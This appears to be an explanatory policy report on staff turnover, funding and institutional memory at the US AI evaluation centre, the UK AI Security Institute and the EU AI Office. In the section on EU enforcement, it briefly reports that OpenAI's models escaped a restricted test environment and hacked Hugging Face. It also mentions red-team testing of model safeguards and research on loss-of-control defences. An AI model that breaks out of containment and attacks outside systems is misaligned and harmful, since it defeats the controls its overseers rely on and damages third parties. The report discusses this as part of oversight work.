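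The same difference explains two conflicting comparisons with Britain's AISI. The Associated Press used the lower figure and put the centre's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer used the higher figure and put AISI's budget at almost six times the centre's. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of $80–90 million.

The loan makes the centre's finances look a little healthier than they are. A manager can spend two years of borrowed money on computing time or a contractor, but using it to hire a biologist for a permanent post would be risky. Funding of this kind therefore tends to create short-term jobs and increase turnover.

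The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre 17 tasks, ranging from measurement research and voluntary standards to national security evaluations and the study of foreign competitors. Divided equally among them, the centre's $15 million comes to less than $900,000 per task, before any spending on duties outside the plan.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Under the order, signed on 2 June, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA would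 decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The halt was only partial at first, since the centre published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in such models, topics the AI Action Plan had specifically called for it to study. By November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Guidance on methods is a partial exception, as NIST's draft on measuring how much a model helps its users is still open for comment.

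Some criticism came from the president's own party. In late June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible (Budd (2026)). He supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that open findings help later researchers and the many private groups that test models. He also pointed out that developers and businesses had been able to use the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to avoid unsafe software.

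Publishing reports is also an easy way to protect against turnover. Researchers at other institutes and universities read a published report, argue with its methods and remember it. If everyone who worked on a test later leaves the centre, a successor can still learn roughly what the team did and why from the report or one of its readers. Corbett and colleagues found that government policies survived in outside networks in this way, though such networks can't preserve findings they never receive.

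When the centre doesn't publish its findings, the main outsiders who know them are the companies whose models it tested. In a dispute in June, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. According to Mitchell in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has no report from the centre to check this against, though it may accurately reflect the researchers' view. If those researchers leave, their successors will have to rely on internal files and Anthropic's account.

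There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a working method for getting round a model's safeguards. A classified archive can also preserve more detail than a public report, and for longer. But only people with security clearance can use it, and a former employee can't discuss its contents informally with a successor. The centre could publish a test's outline and general result while withholding the dangerous details, which would preserve much of the benefit of publication for institutional memory outside the centre.

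In May the Commerce Department had also removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements presumably remain in force and on file, but outsiders have lost the easiest way to remind a company or a new official what was agreed.

### Would it help to be closer to the White House?

The plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, which Reuters relayed in October, followed months of shared control. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. The three officials were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press, in its November story about informal reporting to the White House, established that the three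 had moved.

A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the plan, and the complaint has some merit. Transformer describes the export controls on Anthropic as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but the tests had little influence on the decision. Officials might have consulted the centre's experts if three of them had worked nearby. Supporters of the change also told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

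Critics fear that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. This fear is more reasonable because the White House had already used its influence to halt publication of the centre's reports.

The White House is also an unstable place for the centre to seek a patron. David Sacks, its leading AI adviser, left for an outside advisory council early in 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to follow by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross was clashing with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In October Trump named another official, the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI policy. The centre's staff would have to explain their work again to each new patron, and the centre could lose influence if its patron lost an argument.

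The effect on institutional memory depends on how the three officials would spend their time. If they kept reviewing test plans and answering colleagues' questions, the centre would lose little and its views might get more attention. If they spent their time preparing for White House meetings, the centre would lose three of its most experienced members from a staff of a few dozen, with no sign that it could hire replacements.

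### How much of the harm comes from turnover?

The dispute over Anthropic's models is the closest thing to a test of whether turnover limited the centre's influence. In June 2026 the centre had a director, experienced specialists and recent results on the model in question, but it still had little effect on the decision. Better retention would not have changed that, because the centre lacked authority and political support. Companies and other agencies did not have to listen to it, and more powerful officials wanted to decide for themselves.

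Fall was also in charge when his superiors gave the order to stop publishing. A director with ten years' experience might have negotiated a narrower pause, but could not have refused the order.

Funding is the most likely reason for the gap between the centre's results and those of Britain's AISI. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the centre found, according to Transformer. AISI is much larger than the centre but has no more regulatory power, so legal authority can't explain the gap. Turnover might have contributed, since searching for unusual weaknesses takes experience, but the American team would have been small even without it. The publication halt doesn't obviously explain the gap, because the developers wrote these documents and could have credited the centre.

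Turnover has probably done most harm to work that takes more than a few months. A company deciding whether to give testers deeper access to its models has had to consider what Burns, Fall, Raman and an unnamed successor each wanted, all in the same year. Staff have had to wait on the same four people before deciding which of their 17 tasks to drop. No public record shows how many projects stalled for this reason, so the harm could range from a few postponed meetings to the loss of a year's research.

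These causes also reinforce one another. If the press reports are right, weak political support led to Burns's removal. The centre then had no permanent director to press full-time for money or for permission to publish. Specialists who can't publish, can't hire help and see their findings ignored have stronger reasons to leave than low pay alone. A bill to write the centre into law might break part of this cycle, but it would not oblige a president to take the centre's advice.

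For most of 2025 and 2026, the centre's main problem was that it could not get others to use what it knew. If two or three of the specialists who compared GLM-5.2 with older models left during a hiring pause, the centre could lose some of that knowledge, and its next comparison might be late or wrong. Few people outside the government would be able to notice, because the reports are unpublished.

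## How well has the UK AI Security Institute kept its people and knowledge?

AISI lost its interim director, chief scientist and chief technology officer in 2026, the same year a new government broke up its parent department. AISI continued its testing, and one of its two current directors has worked there since before it became an institute. AISI has clearly recruited well, but how long its ordinary specialists stay is much less certain because its headcounts don't show who has left.

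### Hiring outside the usual rules

The AI Security Institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government", but it has to hire under civil service rules. In 2024 it took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government recruitment. Companies that want the same specialists normally take a week to get someone from application to first day, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

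Civil service jobs normally go to open competition, but the Civil Service Commission can make exceptions. It started with a pilot that let AISI recruit a small number of people under "class approvals", which cover a type of post within agreed limits. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report back regularly. The Commission was satisfied, so it expanded the pilot and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

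This route is fast, but it may not lead to a lasting job. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get highly specialist skills "for a fixed period". To keep someone hired this way, AISI may eventually have to hold the open competition it avoided at the start. Under Gailmard and Patty's model, such a recruit would have less reason to learn the institute's own methods, at least until offered a longer contract. The Commission doesn't give the usual length of these appointments or the share of AISI's staff who hold one.

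AISI also has secondees and consultants, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. For technical jobs, it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Security vetting restricts hiring more than nationality does. Some roles need no clearance, but the middle level usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten or more. AISI can therefore replace leavers quickly in some posts but very slowly in others, even when the applicants are equally good.

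### Pay

The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like. In an advert for one research post, it placed the job outside the government's pay framework for digital specialists because the work required deep expertise in frontier AI.

According to the careers page, the government makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, which apparently excludes the allowance. An engineer with a base salary of £60,000 and an allowance of £40,000 would therefore get a contribution of about £17,400 a year, compared with about £29,000 if the whole £100,000 were base salary. A good pension is also a weaker reason to stay for someone who expects to go back to the United States in two years.

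In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised its two top jobs, whose holders were to lead it as equals. *Director AISI* offered £100,000 to £162,500 to run policy, national security and operations, while *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000 to run the science. The lowest salary for the research job was £67,500 above the highest for the director, so the government evidently expected to pay far more for a leading AI researcher than for a senior official.

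Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote in November that AISI had drawn top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. They didn't say how much less, though by Gailmard and Patty's reasoning the size of the gap matters a great deal for retention.

Civil service pay limits are probably a bigger obstacle to AISI paying more than its budget is, since other officials would reasonably ask why they couldn't have the same. AISI has £66 million a year, which also has to cover other costs. An extra £50,000 for each of 100 technical staff would cost £5 million, or about 8% of the budget. The US centre's budget is far smaller, which leaves much less room for such a raise.

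### A headcount is not a retention rate

AISI had about 200 staff by June 2026. It had grown "from dozens to hundreds" in roughly two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

Growth this fast leaves AISI with few long-serving staff, even if it is good at keeping people. For example, if AISI had 60 staff two years before it reached 200, those 60 would make up only 30% of the 200 even if none had left. If a fifth of the original staff had left each year, 38 would remain, or 19%.

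A rising total also doesn't show how many people leave. A technical staff that grows from 80 to 100 in a year needs 20 recruits if everyone stays and 36 if a fifth of the original 80 leave. An outsider sees a headcount of 100 in both cases, but in the second the remaining staff have almost twice as many newcomers to train.

AISI's job adverts, careers page and review of 2025 give no turnover rate or typical length of stay. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether its engineers tend to leave after one year or three, or whether several members of a team have left together. The most useful figure would be the number of people who worked on AISI's tests in 2024 and are still there.

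Absences can also reduce capacity without anyone leaving. Several AISI employees had taken leave because of mental strain, according to a September 2026 Financial Times report relayed in *Are we creating a monster?* (Lee, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article. The report linked such strain to studying the dangers of AI directly. A turnover rate would not count a biologist on leave, but colleagues would still have to manage without one. Higher pay might do little to prevent such absences.

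### Who left, and where they went

Departures of senior leaders are much better documented. AISI's "About" page listed five leaders in mid-2026, and three of them had left those roles by the start of October. The table also includes the founding director and a senior strategist.

| Person | Post at AISI | Moved | Next job | Later role at AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | August 2025 | Interim director general for AI in the parent department | Oversaw AISI from the department |
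| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ, an intelligence agency | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | 2026 | Starting a non-profit research organisation | Adviser |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | End of September 2026 | Part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution | Vice-chair |
| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy principal | October 2026 | Head of the Cooperative AI Foundation | None reported |

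None of the five went to an AI company. Peter Wallich, a former senior risk adviser at AISI, also chose a non-profit, the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Pay therefore doesn't seem to explain the departures that outsiders know about. But these are mostly prominent people whose moves make news. When a young engineer leaves for a much better-paid job at a company, the move usually isn't announced, so the pattern among technical staff could be completely different.

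Ilott was promoted. His biography as *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists AISI among his responsibilities, so he could still explain old decisions to his successor. Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, then took over as interim director, as Transformer first reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the choice as a further shift from safety towards security.

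The job had no permanent holder for about a year. One likely reason is that Ilott's new post was also temporary at first, and a department can't easily make a permanent appointment to a job that its previous holder may return to. By the time AISI advertised for a director in June 2026, Ilott's title no longer included the word "interim".

AISI made at least one long commitment under Beaumont, although acting heads tend to avoid them. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that began in November 2025 and involves shared data and joint publications. Colleagues may have negotiated much of it before he arrived. He also had an unusual advantage for an interim head, because his predecessor was now his superior and Leung and Irving were still in their posts.

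Leung had been dividing her time since August 2025, when she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 the government announced that she would step back from both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She had helped to establish AISI and build its technical research. As vice-chair she can still explain why it works as it does, but she won't be in the office every day to notice when a new team is about to repeat a mistake.

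### Irving's account

*Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) is the fullest first-hand account of leaving AISI. Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI in December 2023, started work the following April, and served as a research director and then chief scientist. He called the job his favourite to date. He was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and planned to start an organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

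Irving's job broadened during his time at AISI. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 80% of it advising most of AISI's research teams. The effect of losing someone in such a broad role is hard to measure. Each team still has its own experts, but fewer people know what all the teams are doing and can notice, for example, when two teams have found the same fault in a model.

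Irving promised to continue as an adviser. If he and Leung answer their former colleagues' questions, a count of departures overstates AISI's loss. At the US centre, such a count leaves out what was lost through Paul Christiano's recusal. However, advisers tend to have less time as their new jobs grow, and Irving has to build an organisation in a time zone eight hours behind London.

In Irving's view, friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, and officials tended to give AISI more freedom when it used what it had to get results. The Commission's account supports him on hiring, since it expanded AISI's exemption only after seeing the first appointments go well. Both had reason to present the arrangement favourably, but if they are right, some of AISI's freedom depends on officials who remember that earlier exceptions worked. AISI could lose that freedom if those officials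 moved to other jobs.

Irving also came to think he had been wrong to expect that most of the safety work he cared about would fit better inside AI companies. This matters for retention because a government can offer research freedom even when it can't match a company's salary. That freedom is less of an advantage over non-profits, which can offer it without the civil service rules.

He ended by inviting experienced researchers to apply for his job. This suggests he expected to leave before a successor was in place, though AISI may already have had someone in mind.

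### Two directors with long memories

In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, so AISI has a permanent director again. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) presented both men as joining the organisation, but Burnikell was promoted from within. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the government taskforce that became AISI in November 2023. He has held leadership posts there since, most recently running the technical research and evaluation teams. He probably knows as well as anyone why AISI's early testers worked as they did.

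As the prime minister's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete led the work to set up the institute, then left government in July 2024 (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). He returned in March 2026 as a part-time adviser (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). AISI did much of its growing in the 20 months he was away, so he probably knows the reasons for its design better than the reasons for its current methods.

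The advert for the director's job set a minimum stay of three years. This is longer than either previous director lasted, and long enough to start a research programme and see some results. But the advert calls the minimum "an expectation only". It isn't in the contract, and the government can't hold a director to it.

It is less clear whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) has filled the position of chief research officer. AISI wanted someone with a substantial record of original research in frontier AI who would be responsible for its technical vision. UKTN's report on the August appointments mentions nobody in that role, and the two people AISI called its directors in late November were de Zoete and Burnikell. Neither man's published biography describes a career as an AI researcher. If the job is still open, AISI has strong institutional memory among its leaders but has not replaced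 the scientific judgment it lost when Irving left.

### The end of the parent department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the week of 23 July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), and his government promptly decided to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI" and said equals three generations of frontier models. He asked for assurance that AISI could keep its momentum, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

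Ruth Anderson replied for the government that AI was important enough to need its own minister attending Cabinet, Kanishka Narayan, and that AISI would move to the centre of government. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its official page, *AI Security Institute*. Anderson addressed AISI's status, but Tarassenko had asked about time, and a team can still spend months on a move even if its minister attends Cabinet.

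Narayan's appointment provided some continuity, since he had already been the minister responsible for AISI for most of a year. The risk of losing knowledge is greater among officials. Pollitt lists reorganisation as one cause of institutional amnesia, and DSIT's other technology teams have moved to two different departments. An AISI manager who used to ask a colleague in one of those teams about an old agreement may now have to find out which department that colleague works for.

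A more specific worry is whether AISI has kept its hiring freedoms. The Commission granted DSIT the larger allowance for exceptions, and DSIT no longer employs AISI's staff. The Cabinet Office may have inherited the allowance, but somebody would have had to arrange that while also dealing with payroll, contracts and computer systems.

The AI Security Institute did keep recruiting. Its advert for researchers to attack models' safeguards, *Misuse Red Team*, had a deadline of 30 September 2026, at a time when the US centre's hiring was paused. In October it listed eight openings, although at least four, including one for research directors, were general invitations to express interest.

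The one public sign of disruption was a slow reply to Parliament. A committee of MPs asked in July to meet AISI as part of an inquiry, and almost two months passed before anyone confirmed the request. AISI then offered a date when Parliament wasn't sitting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that public institutions shouldn't treat Parliament this way. AISI had changed both its director and its department over those weeks, so the request may have been lost during those changes. The delay may also have been the ordinary slowness of a busy office.

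AISI's worst interruption that autumn came from losing access to new models, not from losing staff. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and access returned after 17 days. Companies give that access voluntarily, so keeping all its testers wouldn't have prevented the interruption.

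AISI still had the prime minister's attention in late November. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written on 29 November, discusses the pace of AI development, and Burnham quoted it to MPs the next day. The passages he read out concern companies' use of AI to build their next models and the risk that AI's abilities will grow faster than the means of controlling them, but don't mention AISI's own staff.

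Burnham's response could still affect staffing. He proposed that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If AISI supplied those experts, it would need more of the people who are hardest to hire, and they would work alongside employers who could offer them more money.

### Lasting knowledge or good recruitment?

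Much of what AISI is proudest of shows only that it can attract talented people. It has more than 100 technical staff, many from leading laboratories, which is impressive for a government body, but the total would be the same if half of them had joined recently. Some of its results are also weak evidence of retention. In 2025 AISI found dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse, but a highly skilled team in its first year could have done that. A new team might even have had an advantage, since people who recently left industry know the newest models.

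Measurements that AISI repeats over time are better evidence of lasting knowledge. Through most of 2025 it found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. In 2026 it found that two newer open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only 4 to 7 months behind. These results show that the gap narrowed only if the two sets of tests were comparable. To ensure that, someone in 2026 had to know how the 2025 testers chose their tasks, how many attempts they allowed and which odd results they threw out.

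Either the same people did the work in both years, which would mean AISI kept its staff, or the first group had left and their successors were able to use what they inherited. Both are good signs, but only the second would show that AISI can retain knowledge when staff leave. The same uncertainty applies to its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025 and used two years of testing. AISI's public testing software probably helps in either case, because some recruits will have used it before they arrive.

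Teams that outlive their founders would be even stronger evidence that AISI keeps its knowledge, and it has a partial example. Irving helped to start a safety case team in 2024. AISI later split it into several teams because different dangers called for different work, so the original team no longer exists, but its work has grown. Where companies already had defences, such as safeguards against biological misuse, testers could try to break them. No company had defences against people losing control of an AI system when the work began, so researchers had to build imitation defences and attack those.

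This example doesn't show that the work can continue without Irving, who was still there when the team split. The next comparison of open and closed models will be a harder test, because neither Irving nor Leung will be at the institute.

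## Can the EU AI Office build expertise with fixed-term staff?

The EU AI Office has hired strong technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, but those contracts are too short for the longest enforcement cases. The specialists it plans to recruit in 2027 will start on one-year contracts and can stay for at most six years. A big European Commission case can take more than twice that long, including appeals.

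### The four kinds of post

| Post | What the Commission uses it for | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | Core work, including supervision of contract staff | Until retirement |
| Temporary agent (type "2b") | Filling a permanent post for a set time | Four years, plus one extension of up to two |
| Contract agent (type "3b") | Extra capacity in specialised fields | Six years in total |
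| Seconded national expert | Borrowing someone from a national government | Normally four years |

EU employment law for staff who aren't permanent officials sets the time limits for temporary and contract agents. The Commission's rules limit the length of secondments but allow two more years in exceptional cases. The Commission regularly uses both types of appointment. In August 2026, the European Commission (2026) advertised a temporary agent post (type 2b) in the team reviewing its organisation, and the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) offered an initial one-year secondment to the AI Office.

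Some contract agents can get a job with no end date, but only in "offices, agencies, delegations or representations", according to a July notice (European Commission, 2026). Despite its name, the AI Office apparently doesn't qualify, because it is a directorate inside an ordinary Commission department. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 jobs for 2027, all for contract agents with the six-year limit. These jobs depend on EU budgets that were still under negotiation.

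The law doesn't require such a short first contract. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, offered a water specialist a 36-month contract under the same legal article (*Vacancy notice*, 2026). A longer first contract would give specialists more of the job security that encourages learning in Gailmard and Patty's model.

Contract agents at the highest level work "under the supervision of officials or temporary staff", according to EU Careers' *Contract staff*. A permanent official supervising them could pass on knowledge of a case from one specialist to the next. But if ambitious officials still change posts about every three years, as they did when Pollitt wrote, the supervisor may leave before the specialist does.

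### What the Office can now enforce

In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to changes in the AI Act's timetable. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the changes postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in education and the courts, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models remained 2 August 2026.

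Since that date the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also demand documents and access to models and, during an investigation, interview company staff (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

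The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

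The 2026 changes also gave the Office more to do. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Office now enforces the rules for the system as well as the model. It had planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement in this way and run a supervised testing scheme for companies, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

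### A specialist who joined in 2024

The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Suppose one of them started on 1 October 2024 as a contract agent, and the Office renews the contract every time it can.

| Date | What happens | Time left on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | The specialist starts work | 6 years |
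| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | 4 years 2 months |
| 2 December 2027 | The first postponed high-risk rules apply | 2 years 10 months |
| 2 August 2028 | The remaining high-risk rules apply | 2 years 2 months |
| 30 September 2030 | The contract must end | None |

Suppose also that the Office opens a case in 2028 over a developer's safety testing and fines the company in the summer of 2030. The company has about two months to challenge the fine in the EU's General Court, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice. Every hearing, and any check on whether the company had fixed the fault, would take place after the specialist had left.

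The Commission opened its competition case over Google's shopping service in November 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in June 2017 and won the final appeal in September 2024. Under a six-year limit, a contract agent who joined the day the case opened would have had to leave before the fine.

AI cases may move faster. The Commission took about two years to fine the social network X under the newer Digital Services Act, and the AI Office has good reason to hurry, because a case about an obsolete model protects few people. But the Office doesn't control how long the courts take.

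Hiring in groups creates another problem, because contracts that start together end together. If 20% of the 27 specialists leave each year, about seven will still be there after six years, and all seven will have to leave within a few months of each other when they reach the limit. If 35% leave each year, only about two will still be there, so the Office will lose more experience to the limit if it is better at keeping people.

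### Why an enforcer needs a longer memory

An advisory body such as AISI can revise its assessment of a model when better evidence appears, without having to defend the old one in court. The Commission, however, has to defend a fine mainly on the reasons and evidence it gave at the time. In 2033 its lawyers may have to explain tests that colleagues ran in 2029 on a model no longer on sale. They will need someone who can tell them why the testers chose those settings and threw out certain runs.

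The Commission also has to treat similar cases consistently, which is hard when the rules are so flexible. The code of practice lets companies choose safety measures that they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art", provided they justify the choice. The Office will gradually define what is acceptable through its responses to those justifications.

The AI Office might accept one company's reason for skipping a test in 2026, and new staff might reject the same reason from a rival in 2030. The difference may be justified, perhaps because models have become more dangerous. But if nobody at the Office remembers the first decision, staff may learn of it from the rival's lawyers.

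Some early decisions will concern questions the Act leaves unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Whatever officials decide about that exemption, their successors will need to know why they decided it.

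Enforcement requires an agency to keep better records than advice does. Officials must build a case file and give reasons, because the company has a right to respond and a court may read both. The records are weakest for decisions not to act. When a company's answer satisfies an official, nobody appeals, and the file may contain little more than a note that the matter is closed.

Some of the 2027 jobs should help the Office preserve its institutional memory. It wants operations specialists to keep track of its dealings with each company, and paralegals to manage case files and maintain procedure manuals. But these staff will also be contract agents, so they will have to leave on the same schedule as everyone else.

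### How many people does the Office have?

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, 15 short of its goal of 140. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

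Other counts of the unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 in July, and the New York Times put it at about 40 in September. These differences could reflect a few departures or just different ways of counting. ABC News reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but did not say whether Virkkunen's total already included them.

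The total includes staff who don't work on enforcement. The Office has six units, according to the European Commission, and some of them promote AI research and innovation. Gardhouse and colleagues say that only the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit are responsible for enforcing the rules on AI agents, which are systems that can act with little human supervision.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice proposed 100 full-time staff for the safety unit and 200 for the AI Act overall. The unit now has about 40. It would reach about 80 if it received all 40 of the jobs planned for 2027 and nobody left, or about 72 if a fifth of its present staff left that year.

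Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for more than 200 people to work on the Act when only about 30 of the Office's 85 staff were doing so. In 2026, eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders. The first contracts would also reach their limit in 2030, so the Office would have to replace its most experienced specialists while it was still growing.

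### Why hiring is hard

Pay is the most obvious difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that base salaries for senior technical posts run from about $52,000 to $109,000 at the Office and from $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI. Low taxes for EU staff narrow the gap a little. Senior technical experts in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn between $241,000 and $422,000 before any shares. The Office could never match that, but it is also losing staff to another government. At least two moved to AISI in 2025, although one of the Office's best-known recruits, Friederike Grosse-Holz, had come from AISI.

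The hiring process takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited, Transformer reported. Applicants for the 2027 posts have to register in a central EU database and fill in a separate form for the Office. Those who look suitable may then have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test and do an interview. Applicants must be EU citizens and know a second EU language well enough to do the job, so an Irish engineer who speaks only English can't apply. There is also informal pressure to balance nationalities.

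Leadership posts have also been slow to fill. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. Transformer found both posts still unfilled in September 2025. Specialists who joined in 2024 may therefore have spent at least a sixth of their maximum stay without a permanent head of unit.

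### Competition with national governments

The national authorities that share enforcement with the Office need many of the same skills. A German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national body, more than twice the size of the Office's safety unit. European AI experts are scarce, and many prefer to work in cities such as Paris or Amsterdam, so some may find a national job more attractive than a one-year contract in Brussels.

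Seconded experts don't enlarge this pool, because a national government does without them while they work at the Office. But the Office doesn't entirely lose their knowledge when they go home. A German expert who returns to a German authority will still be enforcing the AI Act, and may work with former colleagues again, since the Office can run joint investigations with national authorities. The Office would find it much harder to get the same help from someone who had joined an AI company.

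### Panels and contractors

The Office can also use the knowledge of people it doesn't employ. Its Scientific Panel of independent experts can formally alert it to risks that affect the whole EU, and the Act allows the Commission to appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate models. Companies and civil society groups contribute through an Advisory Forum. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model, gives the Commission technical support.

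Such bodies take time to set up and have their own turnover. Applications for the Advisory Forum closed in September 2025, and campaigners were still complaining about the delay in April 2026, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The Forum held its second meeting in November 2026, three months after enforcement began. Its two chairs serve two-year terms.

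Contractors can do more of the daily work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided mainly by type of risk. A specialist firm can start sooner than 20 new employees, and it may employ people who would not accept a Commission salary.

The disadvantage is that the firm keeps whatever its engineers learn but don't write down. The Office may own the test and the final report, but if another bidder wins the next contract, someone has to judge whether the new results are comparable with the old. The British telephone regulator OFTEL came to rely on its consultants in this way. The risk is greater for an enforcer, because a company that challenges a fine can attack the test behind it, and the people who built the test may work for someone else by then.

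In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what AI companies report about themselves. Contractors can supply some of that capacity, but only if the Office has enough of its own experts to check the contractors' work.

### The case for fixed terms

Fixed terms have advantages for the AI Office. They bring in a steady supply of recruits who know the newest models. Hiring on contract is slow, but it is usually faster than the open competitions that select permanent officials. Many good researchers who don't want a lifelong career in the civil service would happily spend three years in Brussels.

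Fixed-term contracts also make it easier to replace staff whose skills the Office no longer needs. The 2027 call lists ten kinds of technology specialist, with expertise ranging from computer chips to manipulation, and nobody knows which will matter most in 2033. A permanent appointment could commit the Commission to paying a specialist for 30 years.

These are good arguments for hiring many specialists on fixed terms, but they don't justify making all of them leave after six years. An engineer who has kept up with new models and followed three companies through several investigations is more useful than a recruit who knows only the models. The limit forces out that engineer along with colleagues whose skills are out of date. Keeping some of the best would be enough, since a case needs only a few people who remember how it began.

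The problem extends beyond the AI Office. The European Court of Auditors concluded that EU institutions rely too heavily on temporary staff, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. Staff representatives also see permanent jobs as protecting officials' independence. The staff union Renouveau & Démocratie (2025) objected when press reports suggested that Catherine Day, who chaired an outside group advising on the Commission's future, had questioned whether its civil service should be permanent.

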